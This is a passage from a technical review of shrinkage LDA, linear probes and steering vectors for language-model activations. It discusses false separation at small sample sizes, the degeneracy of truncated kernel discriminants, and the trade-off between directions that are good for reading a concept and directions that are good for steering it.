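|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 0.92 |
| 200 | 1.3 | 0.79 |
| 500 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.56 |

Shrinkage reduces the false separation on the training data but doesn't remove it, because it doesn't reduce the noise in the mean difference δ. With equal variances, nearest centroid would show an AUROC of 0.84 on the same 200 training examples. If trained on 500 texts in 4,096 dimensions, it would separate two classes with identical distributions by 5.7 standard deviations on those texts.

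A real difference is exaggerated too. If the true separation is 2, which allows an AUROC of 0.92, then 100 examples per class in 100 dimensions give LDA about 0.99 on the training texts and 0.79 on new ones. For large balanced samples, the squared separation on new texts is approximately

(1 − c)M⁴/(M² + 4c).

Only M and the ratio c appear here. *Asymptotic Generalization Bound of Fisher's Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2012) also finds that this ratio mainly determines how well LDA generalises when samples outnumber dimensions.

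Scores computed only on the training texts cannot show whether a 0.92 comes from noise or from the concept. Scores on held-out texts can, provided that the researcher has not used those texts to choose γ, the layer or the token position. Refitting the probe with shuffled labels is a useful additional check, because it shows how much separation noise produces at the same n and d. This check fails for probes with a tiny ridge when n is well below d, because such probes separate the training texts almost perfectly under any labelling.

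*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of how language models represent arithmetic, computes discriminant eigenvalues in the full activation space but does not interpret them, because sampling noise inflates them at 0.7 to 2.4 examples per dimension. It counts a direction as confirmed only if the direction passes both a permutation test with 1,000 label shuffles and a test based on five-fold cross-validation.

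### Pooled and per-class shrinkage

Software can shrink a within-class covariance in two ways. Pooled shrinkage computes one matrix S from all the classes and shrinks it. Per-class shrinkage estimates a covariance for each class, shrinks each one with its own γ, and averages the results. The two methods give the same result when every class gets the same γ, but per-class shrinkage can fail completely when there are few examples per class.

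With two examples in a class, the deviations from the class mean are r and −r, which both give the matrix rrᵀ. Ledoit and Wolf's formula estimates the error of S from how much these matrices differ, so the estimated error is zero and γ = 0. Averaging over the classes then gives the unshrunk pooled covariance, which is singular.

Pooling avoids this because deviations from different classes do differ. A smaller error remains because the k deviations within a class sum to zero, so only k − 1 are independent, but a standard Ledoit–Wolf function counts all k. The table shows the resulting γ when all the true variances are equal and d is much larger than n, in which case the best γ is 1.

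| Examples per class | Per-class γ | Pooled γ, 77 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Multiplying the pooled γ by n/(n − L), where L is the number of classes, corrects the count and brings every value in the last column to nearly 1. A binary concept has only two classes to pool, so pooling has a smaller advantage over per-class shrinkage. With ten examples per class, the values are 0.85 for pooling and 0.80 for per-class shrinkage.

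Pooling relies on the classes having similar covariances. With 10 positive examples and 1,750 negative ones, the pooled matrix reflects almost only the negatives. If the positives vary in other ways, the probe does not account for that variation.

### How balanced sampling breaks truncation

*Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, by Lingxiao Qu, proves that truncation can completely discard the class differences. In k-shot sampling, a researcher draws k labelled examples from each of L classes, so n = kL. Qu examined KLPCDA, a family of seven methods that express each direction as a weighted sum of the training vectors. Their matrices are therefore n by n, with one row per text rather than one per coordinate.

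In this form, the within-class matrix W acts on a list of n numbers, one per text. With balanced classes, it subtracts the class average from each number and divides the result by L. A list that is constant within every class therefore becomes zero, and a list that averages to zero within every class is scaled by 1/L. W thus has just two eigenvalues, 0 (occurring L times) and 1/L (occurring n − L times). The between-class matrix B produces only lists that are constant within each class. W maps these lists to zero, so a truncated pseudo-inverse of W removes everything B produces.

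Qu checked this on embeddings from Banking77, a set of customer questions sorted into 77 banking intents. With five examples per class, W had 77 eigenvalues of 0 and 308 of 1/77, to numerical precision. The operator of the KLPCDA variant that divides between-class by within-class variation should then be exactly zero, and its computed eigenvalues were rounding errors of about 10⁻¹². In the variant that divides total by within-class variation, all 308 remaining eigenvalues were equal, so they could not be used to rank the directions.

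The main problem also occurs with unbalanced classes, because B lies in the null space of W whatever the class sizes. Balanced classes only add the ties between eigenvalues. An ordinary LDA probe with a d by d pseudo-inverse loses less, because part of δ generally lies within the span of the deviations.

The degeneracy made accuracy depend on the number of processor threads. Splitting a sum among threads changes the order of the additions, which changes the last digits of the result. This normally has no visible effect, but when eigenvalues are tied or should be zero, those digits determine which directions the software returns. Qu repeated the calculations with 16, 8 and 1 threads. The accuracy of three truncated variants changed by up to 7, 8 and 12 percentage points, and that of the variant with a zero operator by up to 57. Logistic regression, nearest centroid and versions with a ridge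 gave identical accuracies with all three thread counts.

An early version of Qu's code included a small ridge. Three variants then returned identical accuracies, which looked like a fault, so Qu replaced the ridge with truncation. Later analysis showed that a vanishing ridge should produce identical accuracies. Qu concluded in the first draft that a tuned probe beat every KLPCDA variant on three of the four datasets, but withdrew that conclusion for the regularised versions in the revision.

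### Shrinkage LDA on text embeddings

Replacing truncation let Qu test how much a within-class covariance helps when labels are scarce. Qu used four datasets, Banking77, CLINC150 (150 intents), TREC (6 question types) and AG News (4 news topics), and three models that turn each text into a vector. MiniLM (d = 384) and BGE-large (d = 1,024) are bidirectional encoders, in which each token's representation can depend on the whole text. E5-Mistral (d = 4,096) is a generative language model adapted to produce embeddings. With 2, 3, 5 or 10 examples per class, there were 48 combinations of dataset, model and sample size, and Qu averaged the results for each over ten random draws. For E5-Mistral, c ranged from 512 down to 2.7.

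Shrinkage LDA used pooled deviations and the Ledoit–Wolf intensity. The main alternatives were nearest centroid and a tuned probe, a logistic regression whose penalty was chosen by cross-validation on the training examples. An earlier comparison used the default penalty and underestimated the probe's performance by 3 to 4 points.

On E5-Mistral, shrinkage LDA beat both the tuned probe and nearest centroid in all 16 settings, by an average of 3.1 and 7.1 points respectively. On BGE-large, it lost to nearest centroid in all 16 settings. Across all 48 settings, it matched or beat the tuned probe in 26 and nearest centroid in 20. The table gives accuracies on Banking77 with five examples per class.

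| Method | MiniLM | BGE-large | E5-Mistral | E5-Mistral reduced to d = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned probe | 79.7% | 85.4% | 72.0% | 71.9% |
| Nearest centroid | 76.8% | 84.6% | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| Shrinkage LDA | 77.1% | 82.1% | 76.0% | 75.4% |

Qu noticed only after seeing the results that shrinkage LDA gained more over nearest centroid on E5-Mistral than on BGE-large, so the study tested this difference again with criteria fixed in advance. The gain was larger on E5-Mistral in all 16 matched pairs, by 8.6 points on average. It was still larger in all 8 pairs tested after E5-Mistral's embeddings were projected onto 1,024 principal components, so the number of dimensions doesn't explain the difference. In a test on Banking77 with more labels, using a regularised relative of LDA, E5-Mistral's extra gain fell from 14.7 points at ten examples per class to 11.4 at thirty.

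Since nearest centroid is LDA at γ = 1, the results on BGE-large imply that the Ledoit–Wolf intensity was too low for classification there. Choosing γ by cross-validation, with 1 among the candidates, might have avoided most of the loss. The miscounted deviations could contribute at two examples per class if the implementation didn't correct for them, but they can't explain why nearest centroid also did better at ten examples per class. A more likely reason is that the Ledoit–Wolf formula ignores where the class means differ.

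The gains on E5-Mistral also started from low baseline scores. Even with shrinkage LDA, E5-Mistral matched the better of BGE-large's two baselines in only 4 of 16 settings, all of them on TREC. Switching to BGE-large would usually have worked better than whitening E5-Mistral's embeddings, but interpretability researchers cannot switch models because the model is what they are studying.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to probes on activations. The study has a single author and tested only one decoder-based embedder, E5-Mistral, whose behaviour may not be typical of language models. Qu confirmed the degeneracy on residual-stream activations from a generative model as it wrote, but the proof already guaranteed this result because it applies to vectors from any source. All the accuracy tests used sentence embeddings and at least four classes, and the two largest datasets pooled deviations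 from 77 and 150 classes. With ten examples per class, a probe for a single concept has 18 independent deviations, compared with 693 for Banking77, so its covariance estimate would be far worse.

Qu suggests a quick check. If nearest centroid performs much worse than a tuned probe in a pilot run, the raw distances are probably misleading and whitening may help. The study didn't test this as a decision rule.

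### Covariance-adjusted directions in language models

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe the best-known probe of this kind for language models. They looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones in LLaMA-2 models, using simple sentences such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". Their mean-difference probe, which they call a mass-mean probe, scores a statement by δᵀx. A second version uses δᵀΣ⁻¹x, where Σ is computed from deviations around the class means, which makes it LDA.

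"The Geometry of Truth" proposes the mass-mean probe, which uses the difference between the class means, to avoid a weakness of logistic regression. Suppose truth has a direction, and another feature that varies in the data has a direction that isn't perpendicular to it. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from the other feature to reduce interference, so they no longer point along truth. The plain mean difference still points along truth if the other feature is unrelated to truth in the data. Adjusting for the covariance brings the tilt back, and the paper proves that for Gaussian classes with equal covariances and unlimited data, the adjusted probe has the same direction as logistic regression.

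This tilt helps only where the other features vary as they did in training. Marks and Tegmark therefore used the adjusted probe only on held-out statements from the training dataset, and the plain probe on every other dataset. Their main comparisons average over those other datasets, so they test the mean difference without the covariance adjustment. In these comparisons, mass-mean probes were about as accurate as logistic regression for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models and less accurate for the 7-billion-parameter model.

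They also added each probe's direction to the activations and measured how far the model's true-or-false answers for false statements moved towards its answers for true ones, where 1 is a complete change. With probes trained on statements about cities, the mean difference scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter model and logistic regression scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model the scores were almost equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

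Small samples complicate the adjusted probe. One of the datasets, which compares pairs of numbers, has 1,980 statements, and 80 percent of them (1,584) go into training. That is fewer than the 5,120 dimensions of LLaMA-2-13B's activations, so S has no inverse and the adjusted probe needs some form of regularisation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) later used mass-mean probes alongside logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network to test whether truth directions carry over to logical variations of a statement. Qu's comparison of nearest centroid with shrinkage LDA tests the covariance adjustment more directly, and which did better depended on the model.

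Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, used Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to estimate directions for categories such as "mammal" from the vectors that Gemma assigns to the words in its vocabulary. They took 957 related concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings. A category usually has far fewer words than the vectors have dimensions. Their estimator, a variant of LDA, multiplies the mean vector of a category's words by the inverse of those vectors' shrunk covariance. They report that a category's direction is perpendicular to the one that distinguishes its members, and that sibling categories form the corners of a simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle.

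A later LessWrong post, *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, argues that the same perpendicular directions and shapes appear practically everywhere, including where no hierarchy exists. This is plausible because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically within about 1 degree of perpendicular. Near-perpendicular vectors are therefore weak evidence of structure unless unrelated words give a clearly different result. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) treats the hierarchical geometry as real and attributes it to how often words occur together in text. Neither objection is about shrinkage, and a better covariance estimate wouldn't settle the dispute.

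A more recent use measures separation without building a classifier. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, study repetition and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, in 23 models from four families. They describe each behaviour with a few coordinates that are comparable across models, and score how well these separate texts with the behaviour from texts without it:

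δᵀR[(1 − γ)S + γτI]⁻¹Rδ.

S is the within-class covariance of the few coordinates, and R is a diagonal matrix that gives less weight to coordinates that match poorly between models. If R is the identity and γ is 0, this is the estimated squared separation from the LDA rule, also known as the Fisher score.

Wang and colleagues set γ = 0.1 by default to stabilise the inverse. A direction with a sample variance of 0.01τ is then treated as having a variance of 0.109τ, which cuts its contribution by a factor of 11, while a direction of average variance is unaffected. A fixed γ is easier to defend here than in a raw activation space, because with few coordinates S is usually already close to Σ. Having few coordinates also limits false separation. With 100 examples per class and no real difference, the unshrunk score would average about 0.2 for 10 coordinates, compared with 4.1 for 100. The 0.2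 figure assumes that the coordinates were chosen without using the labels. Wang and colleagues, however, first select model components with a classifier trained to detect the behaviour. Picking the 10 most discriminating out of thousands can bring back much of the false separation unless the score is computed on texts that were not used for selection.

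## Directions for reading a concept and for steering it

Researchers often use the same vector to detect a concept and to steer a model towards it. Sadeghi and Becker tested whether one vector can do both well by varying the ridge λ in

w = (S + λI)⁻¹δ,

where S is the within-class covariance. They rescaled every w to length 1. Raising the ridge turns w towards the mean difference δ, as raising the equivalent intensity γ = λ/(λ + τ) does. A researcher who tunes γ for a probe therefore also changes how well its direction steers.

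In the earlier two-dimensional example, the covariance has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and δ = (1, 0). The formula gives weights w proportional to (1 + λ, −0.8). The angle between w and δ is 39 degrees with no ridge, 22 degrees at λ = τ (γ = 0.5), and 4 degrees at λ = 10τ (γ = 0.91).

### Filters and patterns

In this example, the probe's negative weight on the second coordinate helps it read the concept. But adding (1, −0.8) to an activation vector lowers the second coordinate, even though that coordinate isn't lower in texts with the concept than in other texts.

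Sadeghi and Becker explain this with a result that Haufe and colleagues published in 2014 for linear models of brain-imaging data. The filter is the vector w that reads a signal through the score wᵀx. The pattern is Σw, where Σ is the covariance of all the activations. Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one coordinate and the score, so the pattern describes how the activations change as the signal changes. For LDA, w is the inverse within-class covariance times δ, and the pattern is

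Σw = (1 + π(1 − π)δᵀw)δ,

a multiple of δ. In the example with balanced classes, Σ has rows (1.25, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −0.8) gives (0.61, 0). LEACE uses both vectors, because it measures the concept with the filter and moves the activations along the pattern.

This argument favours δ for steering, but it describes only how activations vary across texts. Part of δ might have no effect on the model's later layers, or those layers might respond to other directions, so the best steering direction has to be determined by experiment.

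### What a vanishing ridge gives

As λ goes to zero, w approaches the LDA direction, also called the Fisher discriminant, if S has an inverse. If n is less than d, w instead approaches the part of δ in the directions in which the sample has no variance, as in the earlier example with γ = 0.001. This happens because multiplying δ by λ(S + λI)⁻¹ scales its component along an eigenvector with sample variance s by λ/(s + λ), which goes to 0 if s is positive and stays at 1 if s is 0.

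The Fisher discriminant would weight each component of δ according to its true variance. The limit instead discards every component whose variance was measured in the sample and treats all the others alike. Sadeghi and Becker's experiments are in this regime. For sentiment, they estimated S from 1,000 reviews, so in LLaMA, with d = 4,096, the limit uses only the part of δ that lies in the directions with no sample variance, of which there are at least 3,098. For truthfulness, they had 2,944 answers, so there are at least 1,154 such directions.

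### Probing and steering along the same path

Sadeghi and Becker tested 13 ridges from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, along with δ itself, in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They used one layer slightly before the middle of each model. They computed the directions from half of their questions and reviews and tested them on the other half.

To steer, they scaled w to a fixed fraction of each activation's length and added it to the activations from the end of the prompt onwards. For truthfulness, they measured how much this raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they ended part of a review with "Overall, the experience was" and measured the change in the odds of positive words against negative ones.

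A harder push usually has more effect, but it also disturbs unrelated text. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all directions at push strengths that produced the same small side effect. They measured the side effect as the change in the model's next-token probabilities on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The table converts their best ridges into γ. Each range covers the tested values that performed within one standard error of the best. The last two columns come from a control experiment in which the probe and the steering prompts used matching texts.

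| Concept and model | Probing | Steering | Probing, matched | Steering, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.50–0.76 | 0.997 | 0.50–0.76 | 0.990–0.997 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.50 | 0.990–0.997 | 0.50–0.76 | 0.990 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.24–0.50 | 0.97 | 0.24–0.50 | 0.76–0.91 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.990–0.997 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.76–0.91 | 0.97–0.997 |
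| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.50 | 0.91–0.97 | 0.76 | 0.91–1 |

Steering worked best at a higher γ than probing did in every row. Near λ = τ, the held-out AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for δ. Steering was strongest at λ between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ steered only 21 to 64 percent as strongly as δ, and no direction steered clearly better than δ. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as δ. An intermediate direction chosen on one set of held-out reviews steered 27 to 56 percent more strongly than δ on another set.

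Most of the loss in steering occurs because, near λ = τ, w has a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with δ but can push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard within the limit on side effects. Sadeghi and Becker predicted the steering curves by assuming that only the part of the push along δ matters. Across the 14 directions, their predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00. But the predictions were too low for Gemma, and for sentiment in the other two models, so other parts of the push can also steer.

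### Why a γ of 0.97 differs from 1

A ridge of 32τ barely affects the relative weights of directions with ordinary variance but greatly reduces the weight of a dominant one. In the earlier example with one variance of 10,000 and 4,095 variances of 1, the dominant direction gets about 1/91 the weight of each other direction.

That can matter for steering because δ is also an estimate. Suppose the true class means in this example are 4 units apart in a background direction, and a researcher has 500 balanced texts. The estimated δ has an expected squared length of about 129, of which 16 is signal, 33 is noise in the background and 80 is noise in the dominant direction. As a probe, it is barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.51, because variation in the dominant direction accounts for most of the variation in the score. Yet its cosine with the true difference is 0.35, so adding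 it still moves activations towards the concept. A ridge of 32τ removes nearly all the noise in the dominant direction and raises the cosine to 0.57. No ridge can remove the background noise, because the background directions all have the same variance as the signal's direction.

Gemma's results resemble this example. Its δ had an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment but still steered the model. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of δ that neither separates the classes nor steers. They do not say how much of that component is sampling noise.

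However, Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering along δ was usually more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples separated well along it. The study used 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality with Llama 2-7B-Chat. Braun compared different behaviours, while Sadeghi and Becker compared different directions for the same concept. Good separation may therefore help predict whether a concept can be steered, even if it doesn't identify the direction that steers it best.

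### How stable the result is

In the main sentiment experiment, the probe used the first 120 words of a review, but the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When both used the short prompt, the direction at λ = τ steered 22 to 54 percent as strongly as δ, compared with 76 to 100 percent in the main experiment. The advantage of an intermediate direction disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31 percent in Qwen. The best γ for probing still differed from the best γ for steering, but the exact values depended on which texts were used to compute S and δ.

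A probe's performance also depends on token position. A probe fitted at the last token lost up to 0.10 AUROC when Sadeghi and Becker applied it to every token and kept the highest score.

They repeated the main comparison at ten depths in each model, with six directions instead of 14. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best range for steering lay closer to δ than the best range for probing, although the two ranges overlapped in four of them. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where δ did not steer the model at all. Rotating the activations towards w instead of adding w gave the same ordering in the four cases where rotation could reach the chosen side effect.

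The results were less clear-cut for a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards "I don't know" on factual questions and counted how often uncertain wrong answers became abstentions. The probe direction raised this rate by 28 percentage points in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, about the same as δ (30 and 18). In LLaMA, it raised the rate by 32 points, compared with 44 for δ. Cross-validation had chosen ridges between 3τ and 32τ for this probe, so its direction was fairly close to δ.

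The paper lists several limits. It covers three models and three concepts, mostly at one layer per model. The truthfulness directions come from the same dataset as the test questions, so they may not work on other questions. A larger margin for the true answer can leave the model's answer unchanged, and a small side effect on neutral sentences does not guarantee a small one on the task.

The ridges also came from a grid rather than a shrinkage formula. If one direction dominates the variance, OAS can give a γ close to zero, far below the best values for either use. A researcher with few labels could start a probe near λ = τ and a steering direction near δ, then check both on held-out texts. Sadeghi and Becker advise against reusing a probe direction for steering without such a check.

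Reading and steering also require different rules for moving a direction between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of each pair of models. A steering direction is a displacement, so the map from model A to model B applies to it directly. A probe is a set of weights, so it needs the transpose of the map from B to A. Probes for truthfulness and sentiment moved this way kept 81 to 91 percent of the target probe's AUROC above chance, but probes moved into Gemma with the steering rule kept at most 17 percent. Moved with the steering rule, δ kept 44 to 93 percent of its steering effect, though this range is only roughly comparable with the probes' because AUROC changes little near its maximum.

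*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) also found that δ generally steered better than LDA with a very small ridge, and suggests that a reliable covariance estimate needs far more samples.

### Steering methods that need a covariance

Adding the same vector to every activation changes the mean but not the covariance. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Representation Surgery* that this translation makes the smallest mean-square change of any affine edit that moves one class's mean onto the other's and leaves the other class unchanged. It requires only the two means and a way to decide which activations to move, not the covariance.

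Singh and colleagues also derived an edit that matches the class covariances. If the two classes' covariances have the same eigenvectors, the edit scales the activations along each eigenvector by the ratio of the target class's standard deviation to the source class's. When a classifier identified people's professions from Llama-2-7B's representations of their biographies, matching the means reduced the typical gap between the shares of men and women it classified correctly from 0.143 to 0.139. Matching the covariances as well reduced the gap to 0.085, but accuracy was 0.3 percentage points lower than with no edit.

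This edit needs more examples than any other method here because it requires a separate, invertible covariance for each class. Singh and colleagues first reduced the Llama vectors to 768 dimensions by principal component analysis, and even then each class needs at least 769 examples. As in whitening, underestimating the source class's variance along a direction would stretch that direction too much. Shrinking both covariances would make the edit computable with fewer examples. At γ = 1, the edit reduces to a translation and a uniform rescaling by the ratio of the classes' average standard deviations.

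In *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention*, Jiang, So and colleagues (2025) had fewer than ten answers per question in a 4,096-dimensional space. They describe the desirable answers to each question by an ellipsoid, with a centre and a covariance that sets its shape, and train a low-rank edit to move activations into these ellipsoids. To estimate the covariance, they pool the deviations of desirable answers over all questions and shrink the result towards its diagonal. Their β is the weight on S, so γ = 1 − β.

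Pooling answers across questions gives many more samples than any one question, but it assumes that answers to every question vary in the same way. TruthfulQA, the dataset, has only 2,585 true answers, so even the pooled covariance is singular without shrinkage. Jiang and colleagues measure deviations from centres they have shifted away from the undesirable answers. This adds the squared shift to the estimated variance, which lengthens the ellipsoids along the directions of the shift and weakens the penalty for moving too far that way. Shrinkage towards the diagonal would not remove this added variance from the individual coordinates.

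A large unlabelled sample avoids much of the difficulty. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) estimates the activation covariance from 50,000 samples and the concepts' cross-covariances from 1,000. In 4,096 dimensions, 50,000 samples give c = 0.08. The paper also proves that a common form of steering, which removes each activation's component along δ, is LEACE for activations with zero mean and identity covariance. This form of steering is therefore the fully shrunk eraser without the correction for the mean.

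Their own method, MidSteer, replaces one concept with another. Let k₁ and k₂ be the cross-covariances of the activations with the source and target concepts. For one concept of each kind, the edit simplifies to

x + (k₂ − k₁) · k₁ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (k₁ᵀΣ⁻¹k₁).

Like LEACE, the method reads the concept with one vector, Σ⁻¹k₁, and moves activations along another, k₂ − k₁. Setting k₂ to zero gives LEACE. Replacing Σ with any positive-definite matrix still gives the fitting data the intended cross-covariance, k₂. Shrinkage therefore changes how far the edit moves individual activations, while errors in k₁ and k₂ depend on the smaller sample.

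Gaintseva and colleagues tested replacing toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. At the highest strength, MidSteer lowered the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and left the rating for four unrelated concepts at about 8.5 out of 10. Plain steering did not reduce toxicity and lowered the rating to 3.1. A version of LEACE that reverses a concept instead of erasing it reduced toxicity only to 0.346 but also kept the rating at about 8.5.

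Unlike plain steering, the reversed LEACE edit uses the covariance and also subtracts the mean first. At this strength, plain steering shifts every activation by five times the mean's component along the steering direction. That shift may cause part of the damage to unrelated concepts, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the covariance.
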